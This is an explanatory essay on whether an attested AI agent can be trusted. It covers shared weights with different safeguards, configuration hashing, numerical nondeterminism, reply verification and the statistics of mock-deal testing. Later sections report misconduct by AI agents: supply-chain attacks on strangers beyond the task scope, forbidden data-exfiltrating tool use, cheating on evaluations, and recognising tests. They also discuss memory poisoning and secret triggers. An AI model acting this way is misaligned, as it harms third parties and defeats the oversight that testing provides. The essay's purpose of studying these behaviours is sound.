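Anthropic currently offers one set of model weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and its *System Card* (2026) calls them two configurations "sharing identical model weights".

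Fable's cybersecurity safeguards show how much this can matter. A detector reads the network's intermediate values during every conversation and flags conversations that seem to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

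According to Anthropic, these filters fired so consistently on tests of cyber capability that Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Mythos, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. The gap between the two models is smaller on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, where Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos.

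If Anthropic published a hash of the shared weights, that hash would be correct for both products. It wouldn't show which model wrote a particular reply. The argument from a matching hash assumed that the machine computes its replies with the file it measured. Fable breaks this assumption, openly and for a good reason, when blocked requests are answered by Opus 4.8, which has different weights. A buyer who checked only the main model's hash would have no way to notice.

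The difference is confined to a few subjects. For the previous pair of models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards on average. A customer ordering 400 units of something harmless would probably never encounter them. Even when the safeguards aren't triggered, the model's behavior can depend on the product. Anthropic sets Fable's effort level, which governs how much work it puts into a task, to High in its coding tool and Medium in its chat application. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions in the chat application's system prompt also improved how the model handled harmful requests.

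### Hashing the whole configuration

One reply to all this is that the supplier should hash everything. It can write a manifest, a list with one entry for each part of the system, and compute a single value from it:

*h* = *H*(*H*(weights) ‖ *H*(adapter) ‖ *H*(template) ‖ *H*(prompt) ‖ *H*(settings) ‖ *H*(tools) ‖ *H*(filters))

Here ‖ joins the strings end to end. A change to any part changes *h*. On a machine like Tinfoil's, this takes little extra work because the signed measurement already covers a configuration file.

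Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar approach for research papers, a six-row template. Authors would describe the scaffold (*S*) and context (*C*) in which they tested a model (*M*), and state which combinations of the three their evidence supports. The claim "model *M* is aligned" would narrow to a claim about *M* under one scaffold in one context. The template is meant to encourage honest reporting, and authors may write "not measured" in any row.

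A description in words would not be enough for the buyer, so a manifest has to contain the hash of the exact text of the instructions. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and changed only the wording of the review instructions, so "a four-step review process" would have been a true description of every version. All six models were less accurate on BBQ with forceful instructions to look for bias than with minimal ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 95.0% to 94.0%, but Mistral fell from 89.3% to 66.7%. On TruthfulQA, all six scored higher with forceful instructions to look for misconceptions than with minimal ones, by up to 12 points.

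| Part | What the manifest fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapter | Every learned number | Rounding on different hardware |
| Prompt and template | The wording and the way messages are joined | The messages themselves |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar limits | The random draws |
| Tools | The code that carries out each call | What outside services do and return |
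| Retrieval | The search program and any stored copy of the documents | Pages that someone edits or adds later |
| Memory | The starting contents and the code that saves notes | Notes from later conversations |
| Output filter | Its rules and its own weights | Which messages trigger it |

The middle column is an improvement on a hash of the weights alone, which would still let the supplier write the model's instructions on the morning of the deal. If the supplier published the manifest's hash in March, it can't write new ones for a deal in May. The buyer can also read the system prompt in a few minutes if the supplier shows it. Otherwise, the buyer learns only that the prompt hasn't changed, as with secret weights.

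The last column remains open because the manifest describes files that exist when someone computes the hash, while much of what the network reads arrives later. Suppose the supplier's agent consults a policy page on the company's website before every deal. In testing, the policy is to ship within two days of payment. On the day of the deal, someone changes it to hold all shipments but keep accepting payments. The manifest lists the page's address and the code that fetches it, and neither has changed, so the hash stays the same.

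Let *q* be the probability that the page still has its old text. If the agent honors 98% of its deals with the old text and 10% with the new one, then

*p* = 0.98*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.10 + 0.88*q*,

which exceeds 0.9 only when *q* is above about 91%. The supplier controls the page, so *q* depends on the supplier's intentions, and the buyer is back to judging a company it has never dealt with.

Memory has the same weakness, and more people can exploit it. If the agent saves notes from its conversations, an earlier customer could tell it that this buyer's orders are only tests and need no delivery. The manifest would show only that the approved code saved the note.

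The supplier can close some of these gaps by giving up features. An agent with no retrieval, no live tools and an empty memory reads only its fixed prompt and the buyer's messages, so nobody else can influence it once it is running. But it can't look up whether 400 units are in stock. As a compromise, the machine could sign a hash of the agent's memory at the start of each conversation, so that the buyer can check whether it has changed since the last one. The machine could also log every document the agent reads, which would help the buyer in a dispute, but only after the buyer had lost money.

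Some of *C* never passes through the machine. For example, the agent may take the order, charge the buyer and send a correct instruction to the warehouse, but a manager there cancels it.

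## Why identical weights can give different outputs

If the buyer sends an agent the same message twice, the two replies can differ even when the supplier's manifest fixes everything it can and the agent has no tools and an empty memory. The program may have drawn different random numbers when it chose the tokens, or the machine may have rounded its arithmetic differently.

The random draws are deliberate and easy to repeat. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most inference engines (the programs that run language models) use these numbers. The engine generates one random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the highest value of

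*z* + *T* × *g*,

where *z* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. The random numbers follow a distribution under which each token wins with exactly the probability that the standard formula gives it. With the same seed, the engine adds the same numbers to the same scores and picks the same token. At a temperature of zero the random numbers drop out, and the engine simply picks the token with the highest score.

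A fixed seed or a temperature of zero removes the variation that comes from sampling, but runs can still differ because the machine rounds as it computes the scores for possible next tokens, and the rounding can change from one run to the next. This second kind of variation is called numerical nondeterminism, and no seed controls it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Any value between 1 and the midpoint, about 1.0039, rounds to 1.

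Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the upper line, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to pass the midpoint. In the lower line, each is added to the 1 separately and is rounded away.

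FP32, a four-byte format with 24 binary digits, gives the same answer in both orders here, but it reduces the errors without eliminating them. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and the last digits of that sum depend on the order even in FP32. Adding more numbers allows more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them up after each of 10,000 shuffles, and gets 102 different answers.

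A language model adds up thousands of products to get an intermediate value, and it computes many such values for every token.

### How one rounding step changes a text

Suppose 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 are the last three terms in the score for "ship", and "keep" scores exactly 1. At a temperature of zero, the agent writes "ship" if the terms are added in the order that gives 1.0078125. The other order produces a tie, and an engine that breaks ties by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary could write "keep".

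Real models often come this close to a tie. Yuan and colleagues compared a model's two answers to the same question at a temperature of zero. The answers matched word for word until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". At that point, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run's probabilities correspond to a difference of 0.125 between the two words' scores, which is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a difference of one rounding step changed the word.

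After that token, the network is continuing two different texts. Rounding causes only the first difference between the runs. The later ones arise because the texts differ, and they can be as large as the differences between any two answers.

### Where the order comes from

The engine splits each long sum among the many small processors ("cores") of a graphics processor (GPU), and the way it splits the sum depends on several things that a hash of the weights doesn't cover.

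One cause is the number format a machine uses for arithmetic. The hash fixes the digits in the file but not this format, so the same file can run with coarse rounding on one machine and fine rounding on another. For example, LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout, which doubles the memory and running time compared with BF16 and is therefore impractical for many commercial services.

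The type of GPU matters because engines use different kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication, on different chips. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a GPU sums 10,000 copies of 0.01². The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 about 0.99999905, because their kernels group the terms differently.

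If a model is too large for one GPU, the engine splits it across several, and each computes part of a sum. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two. Across different kinds of chips, some of the variation has causes other than rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) ran 100,000 automatically generated models on several hardware platforms and traced the discrepancies mainly to faulty implementations of operations, differences in how platforms handle exceptional values and schedule instructions, and undefined behavior.

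Even on a single machine that never changes, the order in which the GPU adds numbers depends on how many other customers are using it. GPUs work most efficiently on several requests at once, so an engine groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch's size can change the order. "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" shows that, contrary to what many people assumed, the variation in replies is mostly not caused by GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same bits each time, and a language model normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

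The size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, the kernel can give each core complete sums to compute. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, spreads them across those cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order in which the numbers used to compute the buyer's reply are added. No text leaks from one customer to another, and the server as a whole is deterministic, so the same set of requests would produce the same set of replies. But the buyer can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

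### Batch invariance

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. A language model has three operations with long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication, and attention, the step in which the network draws on earlier tokens. Attention is the hardest to make batch-invariant because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and leave it whole when the server is busy. Horace He's version keeps the piece size constant, so it always splits that text into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, and the order of addition stays the same.

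To measure the effect, Horace He gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where they gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

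The fix makes inference slower. In another test, an ordinary engine took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests. Horace He's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

The two engines that He names as nondeterministic, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang's deterministic mode. In tests of 50 trials per prompt, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode gave the same output every time. That mode also accepts a seed with each request, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode that runs on certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. The models its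 developers have checked include a Gemma 2 model but not Gemma 4 31B, the model in the buyer's example, although unlisted models may work too.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes more strictly. It calls an engine deterministic if, with the weights and the rest of the deployment fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state always get bit-for-bit identical tokens and scores. Changes in batch size might prevent this, as might processing a long prompt in chunks of varying length or reusing stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. An engine also does different arithmetic when it reads a finished text in one pass than when it writes the same text token by token.

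Qin and colleagues ran 784 comparisons for each setup, using prompt lengths near the points where such differences tend to appear. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all of them. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed all of them with one attention kernel, but with another it failed 381 of the 384 comparisons between reading text and generating it. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic mode they tested in either engine had mismatches of every kind. The test counts even a difference in the last bit of one score as a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily change any token.

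Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed every comparison on seven models, including Gemma 4 31B, and has a machine-checked proof. The guarantee applies only to one GPU and one fixed configuration, not to other hardware, number formats or compiler versions. Determinism also doesn't mean that the computation is right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned zeros for every request would satisfy their definition.

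Most suppliers probably won't turn on deterministic inference modes. According to *LLM-42* (2026), throughput falls by 56% when a single request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, because every request in the batch must then use the slower kernels. The paper suggests this may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. LMSYS recommends its own mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Other methods may reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead of making every kernel batch-invariant, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. For now, a buyer should expect numerical nondeterminism unless the supplier's configuration file shows that a deterministic mode is on.

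### One model on twelve configurations

"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and a different wording often makes no practical difference. Yuan and colleagues measured how often it does. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (Nvidia L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was as follows, in percentage points.

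| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

(FP16 is another two-byte format, with three more binary digits than BF16 and a smaller range.)

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems out of 30. The two DeepSeek models vary most because they reason at length before answering. A longer text has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, and an early change can change everything after it. The first model's answers also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem in BF16.

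The figures for AIME are unusually large because it has few problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16. Its output text still diverged on more than 90% of those problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. None of the four models has more than 8 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues caution that models above 70 billion might behave differently.

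They also ran the models with random sampling and averaged the accuracy over many attempts. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the averages in BF16 varied by 0.6 to 1.7 points across six configurations. With 30 problems and 16 attempts, chance alone can move an average by about that much. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages in FP32 were identical in all six configurations. So at temperatures above zero, numerical nondeterminism seems to have roughly the same effect as a new random seed, changing which replies the model gives but not noticeably changing their quality.

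### Three kinds of sameness

The claim that two machines "behave the same" can mean at least three things:

- Identical outputs: given the same text and the same seed, both machines write the same tokens.
- Identical output distributions: every possible reply has the same probability on both machines, though any two particular replies may differ.
- Similar average behavior: over many tasks, both machines solve about the same share of problems or honor about the same share of deals.

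Two machines running the same weights can produce different outputs but behave similarly on average. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on two Nvidia GPUs, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with the same batch-invariant server and the same requests. The two GPUs produced different tokens in about 58% of calls in the main tests. But the accuracy of each setup differed by at most 0.010 between the GPUs, and all nine of the study's conclusions that could be compared were the same. This comparison used one small model on two chips of the same architecture, so the similarity in average behavior may not hold for other models or GPUs.

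Output distributions are harder to compare than output text, because the comparison requires the probability of each token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, recorded these probabilities for four models on four kinds of GPU. They ran the same question 50 times, each time in a batch with different other questions, and measured how much each probability changed. About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Almost all the large changes were in probabilities between 20% and 80%.

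The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains the pattern. With only two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, a token whose score is ahead by *d* has the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

If rounding adds 0.125 to *d*, a probability of 50% becomes 53.1%, and a probability of 99% becomes 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found that the scores moved by about the same amount everywhere, so rounding noticeably changes a token's probability only when that probability is not close to 0% or 100%. The amount of noise was similar for all four models and all four GPUs.

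(On batch size, Fu and colleagues seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. But Fu and colleagues changed the companion questions on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared machines with different numbers of GPUs.)

### A single decision near a tie

For most purposes rounding noise is harmless, because it averages out and a buyer who wants *p* to be above 0.9 is interested in averages. If an agent honored 96% of its deals in thousands of mock negotiations on one kind of GPU, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect 80% on another.

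A buyer's single deal may depend on a token for which the model is close to a tie. When the gap between scores is much larger than the rounding error, though, rounding makes almost no difference. Suppose the score for "ship" is 2 higher than the score for "keep", and rounding can shift that gap by up to 0.125 either way. At a temperature of zero, the agent ships on every machine. At a temperature of 1, it ships with a probability between 86.7% and 89.3%, depending on the rounding.

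Now suppose the gap is only 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the agent ships with a probability between 48% and 54%, so the buyer should refuse the deal however the machine rounds. At a temperature of zero, the agent always ships if the rounding leaves "ship" ahead, and otherwise always keeps the money. A buyer who tests this exact conversation 1,000 times on a quiet machine may see 1,000 shipments but learn no more than from one test, because the batch size and hence the rounding are the same each time. On the day of the deal, the server is busy, the order of addition changes, and the agent keeps the money.

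At a temperature of zero, the text alone therefore doesn't show when the model's top tokens were nearly tied. An auditor can detect near-ties by recording the scores as well as the text. If "ship" is ahead by much more than the rounding noise, changing the batch or GPU won't change that token. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how sensitive a reply is.

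If the agent reasons at length before deciding, the auditor has to check more than the final token. Every near tie between tokens in the reasoning can send the text in a different direction, and the agent may then reach a different decision with great confidence. This must have happened when a model solved an AIME problem on one machine and failed it on another. The auditor therefore has to run the whole negotiation many times, on different machines and in different batches, and count how often the agent ships.

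These differences can also be deliberate. Möller and colleagues show, with image classifiers, that someone who prepares a model can exploit differences in hardware.

### Re-running the model to check a reply

A buyer who has the same weights can check a supplier's reply by running the model on the same text, with the same settings and seed, and comparing its output with the reply.

The simplest rule is to require the buyer's rerun to match the supplier's output exactly. Karvonen and colleagues note that this works with batch-invariant kernels if the model, engine and device are the same. The manifest then has to list the engine's version, its kernel settings, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs. The match may still fail if the buyer saves time by running the finished reply through the model in one pass, because the supplier's machine generated it token by token. SGLang's deterministic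 mode nearly always failed this comparison with one of its attention kernels.

Without matching hardware and kernels, the buyer needs a tolerance. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Token-DiFR, the buyer takes the supplier's text up to each token and works out which token it would have picked there itself. If the supplier picked a different one, the buyer computes the margin

*δ* = (*z*₁ + *T* × *g*₁) − (*z*₂ + *T* × *g*₂),

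where 1 stands for the buyer's token and 2 for the supplier's. The shared seed gives both sides the same values of *g*, so on an honest machine *δ* comes only from differences in the scores. Suppose that the buyer's own totals are 21.30 for "ship", 21.25 for "keep" and 15.00 for "cancel". If the supplier's agent wrote "keep", the margin is 0.05, and rounding could easily explain it. If it wrote "cancel", the margin is 6.30, and rounding almost certainly can't.

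In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The buyer collects margins from machines it trusts to decide how much deviation to accept, then averages the supplier's margins over many tokens. With about 300 tokens, the method distinguished the full model from a copy quantized to four bits almost without error. The tolerance depends on how much the buyer knows about the hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues had to accept both A100 and H200 GPUs, the margins for one model varied so much that a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. Detection was much better when both sides used the same type of GPU. Attestation can help if it identifies the hardware the buyer should calibrate on.

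The average margin is good at detecting a fault that affects the whole reply, such as the wrong weights or temperature, but is less suited to detecting one altered word. A single margin of 6.30 in a 300-token reply raises the average by only 0.021, and the method also caps very large margins to keep rare outliers from dominating. A buyer who fears that the supplier has changed "ship" to "cancel" should also look at the largest margins.

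When two tokens have nearly equal scores, no tolerance lets the buyer distinguish honest rounding from a deliberate choice. A supplier that prefers "keep" to "ship" can choose "keep" whenever the margin is small enough to pass as rounding. If both sides agree on batch-invariant kernels and identical hardware, the supplier can no longer attribute such a choice to rounding. Without a shared seed, the supplier has even more freedom, because the buyer can only test whether the replies look like typical draws from the model, as the surprisal test for swapped models does. The supplier could then generate ten replies, all genuine draws, and send the one that suits it best. If the supplier won't share a seed, the buyer can ask for a temperature of zero, where the seed has no effect.

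Predicting a reply by re-running the model is much harder than checking one. When the buyer checks a reply, it starts each step from the supplier's actual text, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next comparison. To predict a reply, the buyer has to build on its own text, and the first mismatch can change the rest of the reply. If 98% of tokens matched and the mismatches were independent, the chance of predicting a 300-token reply exactly would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. At 99.9%, it would be 74%. With fully deterministic engines on identical hardware, it would be 100%, provided the buyer already knew the seed and every message the agent would receive.

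## What testing the attested model can show

To decide whether to trade, the buyer needs to know how often the agent betrays a customer who has paid, but it doesn't need to predict the agent's replies word for word. It can estimate the betrayal rate by running the agent through many mock deals and counting.

A fixed hash makes such tests more informative than tests of a human supplier, who remembers the last test and may have changed by the next one. A mock deal doesn't change a network's weights, so once the tester clears the text and the memory, the agent starts again from the same state. The tester can replay one negotiation a hundred times, or go back to the middle and try a different message. Testers can also pool their results. If one has run 12 mock deals with a given hash and another has run 17, the buyer has 29 trials of the same weights. Both must have used the same configuration,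 so they should compare manifests too. Without a hash, the supplier could replace the model unnoticed, and nobody would know which trials still applied.

### How many clean trials the buyer needs

Suppose the agent betrays the buyer in a fraction *b* of deals and the trials are independent. The chance that it honors all *n* mock deals is then (1 − *b*)ⁿ. If *b* is 10%, the chance that it honors all 29 of 29 deals is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so it would fail at least one more than 95% of the time. With 28 trials, the chance of a clean record is 5.2%, so 29 is the fewest trials that reach 95%.

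For any *n*, the highest betrayal rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − *b*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *b*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *b*, ln(1 − *b*) is close to −*b*, so

*b* ≈ 3/*n*.

The buyer gains 10 from an honest deal and loses 90 from a betrayal, so it breaks even at a betrayal rate *b* of 10%, and 29 clean trials are enough. A larger possible loss requires many more trials. If a betrayal cost 9,990, the expected gain would be 10 − 10,000*b*, which is positive only when *b* is below 0.1%.

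| Loss from a betrayal | Betrayals must be rarer than | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 29 |
| 990 | 1% | 299 |
| 9,990 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95% describes how reliably the test catches a bad agent. To calculate the probability that this agent will honor the next deal, the buyer also needs a starting estimate of the agent's betrayal rate. If the buyer starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability after *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 29 clean trials that is 96.8%, and the trade is worth about 6.8 on average.

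A buyer can decide in advance to tolerate one betrayal, but it then needs 46 trials instead of 29 to exclude a betrayal rate of 10%. It also has to see every trial, because a supplier could run many sets and publish only the best. An agent that betrays one customer in ten has a 4.7% chance of completing 29 trials without a betrayal, so a supplier that runs 20 such sets has about a 62% chance of getting at least one with no betrayals.

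### Behavior as a rate

The same model, given the same task, may break the rules in one run and follow them in the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this in September 2026 (Souly, Fronsdal et al., *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two earlier models difficult hacking exercises, each with a specified target and an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. It tested whether the models would attack strangers outside the exercise, for example by inserting malicious code into an open-source project that the target used.

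Other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the whole environment, both machines and people. Astra ran at its maximum reasoning effort, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. They ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work in which every approach had failed.

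Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The decimals come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage of the attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Even in one fixed configuration, Astra therefore attacks strangers in some runs and not in others. If every run carried the same 29.2% risk, a tester who tried five runs would have an 18% chance of seeing no attack. At Sol's rate of 6.3%, the chance of seeing no attack in 29 runs would be 15%. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. If that set had 50 runs, the result would rule out only rates above about 6%, which is roughly Sol's rate.

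Models also behave differently from run to run outside simulations. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. Other results are more consistent. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

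A rate is enough for the buyer, who only needs *b* to be below 10%. A clean record supports that conclusion only if four premises hold: the trials come from the same distribution as real deals, they are independent, the tester scores them correctly, and the model does not act differently because it is in a test.

### Trials that resemble real deals

Different testers rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags in the more serious categories and Sol received 73. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, whereas in the AISI simulation it attacked strangers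 in more than one run in four.

Both results can be right, because they count different kinds of misconduct in different situations. Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios to be likely to bring out such attacks. Neither figure shows how often Astra would keep a customer's money. OpenAI added a warning six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

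Mock deals can closely resemble real ones and still give the wrong rate of misbehavior. Souly and colleagues tested Astra in the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most often during early testing. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when they added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. A buyer that tested the agent with that sentence in the prompt would badly underestimate how often it attacks without it.

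An agent's behavior also depends on the options open to it. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs, such as redacting a document, and a choice of three programs that each produced the correct result. One of the programs also did something forbidden, such as sending data to an outside address. Seven models never ran that program when all three were available. After the researchers removed the two harmless programs, the same models ran the forbidden one in 55 of 175 trials, or 31%. A supplier's agent might likewise honor every deal while the warehouse is full, but behave differently once it has taken payment for goods it can't get.

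An average failure rate is even less useful when an attacker chooses the inputs. In another part of the SINGED study, agents ran the bad program in 27 of 60 trials when it was first in the list, and never when it was lower. Each position came up equally often, so the average failure rate was 15%, but an attacker who can get the program to the top of the list succeeds 45% of the time.

The bound has the same limitation. Suppose one message in a thousand contains a phrase that always makes the agent cheat. The agent would still have a 5% chance of a clean record over 3,000 trials, and an opponent who knew the phrase could use it every time. (A secret trigger is the extreme case, since ordinary trials would practically never contain it.)

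In the running example, the buyer can limit its own messages to ones it has tested, but it can't control the pages the agent reads or the messages other customers send the agent.

### Repeated trials and long relationships

A tester who runs one scenario five times learns mostly about that scenario. Suppose a test runs 100 scenarios five times each and finds no betrayals. If all 500 runs were independent, this result would put the betrayal rate below 0.6%. If the agent's conduct depended entirely on the scenario, the test would contain only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%. Most real cases lie between these two. To learn about deals in general, a tester should therefore add new scenarios before repeating old ones.

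If an agent keeps memory between deals, a mock deal that starts with an empty memory tests only its behavior in a first deal. By the fiftieth deal, the agent is reading notes from the previous 49, and its input may look unlike anything in the tests. If the buyer wants to bound the chance of betrayal at any point in a relationship of 50 deals, each trial has to be a whole relationship. The buyer then needs 29 clean relationships, or 1,450 mock deals. Running 1,450 separate first deals would not establish the same bound.

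Long trials are also expensive. Help Net Security reports that when Astra broke into the simulated company network, the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that price, 29 runs would cost about $12,400 and 2,995 runs about $1.3 million.

A tester can save money by writing the agent's memory itself and starting the trial from there. The summaries of failed attempts in Astra's exercises put the model near the end of a long task without anyone having to run the beginning. But the tester has to guess what the memory would really contain by then, so the trials may be less like real use. Souly and colleagues also wrote scenarios without summaries and found that Astra still took unsanctioned actions, so the summaries can't explain all of the misconduct. The two sets of scenarios differ too much for a comparison of their misconduct rates.

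### Scoring the trials

In the SINGED trials that varied the order of the list, every output was correct, even when the agent had used the bad program. A tester who looked only at the redacted document would have recorded no failures. Xu and colleagues prove that when a harmless run and a harmful one return the same output, a judge who sees only the request, the input and the output can't tell them apart better than chance. The buyer therefore needs to check the warehouse records, because an agent that has kept the money can still report that the order was shipped.

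A scorer that misses some betrayals weakens the bound by a predictable amount. If it misses half of them, an agent that betrays 10% of its customers appears to betray 5%, and the buyer needs 59 clean trials instead of 29. But if the scorer can't detect a certain kind of betrayal at all, more trials won't reveal it.

A study's findings can depend on how it scores the model's answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested whether the wording around a harmful request changes how models respond to it. They found a significant effect in 1 of 140 comparisons when a keyword search scored the answers, and in 21 when a language model judged them.

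A high score can also come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a passed test may show only that the model found a way around the task.

### Models that recognize tests

Many models can tell a test from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Each model's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured scores of up to 0.83 on an earlier collection of transcripts.

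Smaller open models are worse at recognizing when they are being tested. Of the 37 that Nayan and colleagues tested, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below a human score of 0.819 from the earlier work. Some of this apparent recognition is only a reaction to format. When the prompts no longer looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622.

Models usually don't mention that they are being tested unless someone asks. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models questions from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed the test, and for Gemma 4 31B, the model in the buyer's example, the figure was 98.7%. Yet each model's internal values could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, so a model's silence is weak evidence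 that it hasn't noticed. Other models mention tests much more often. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

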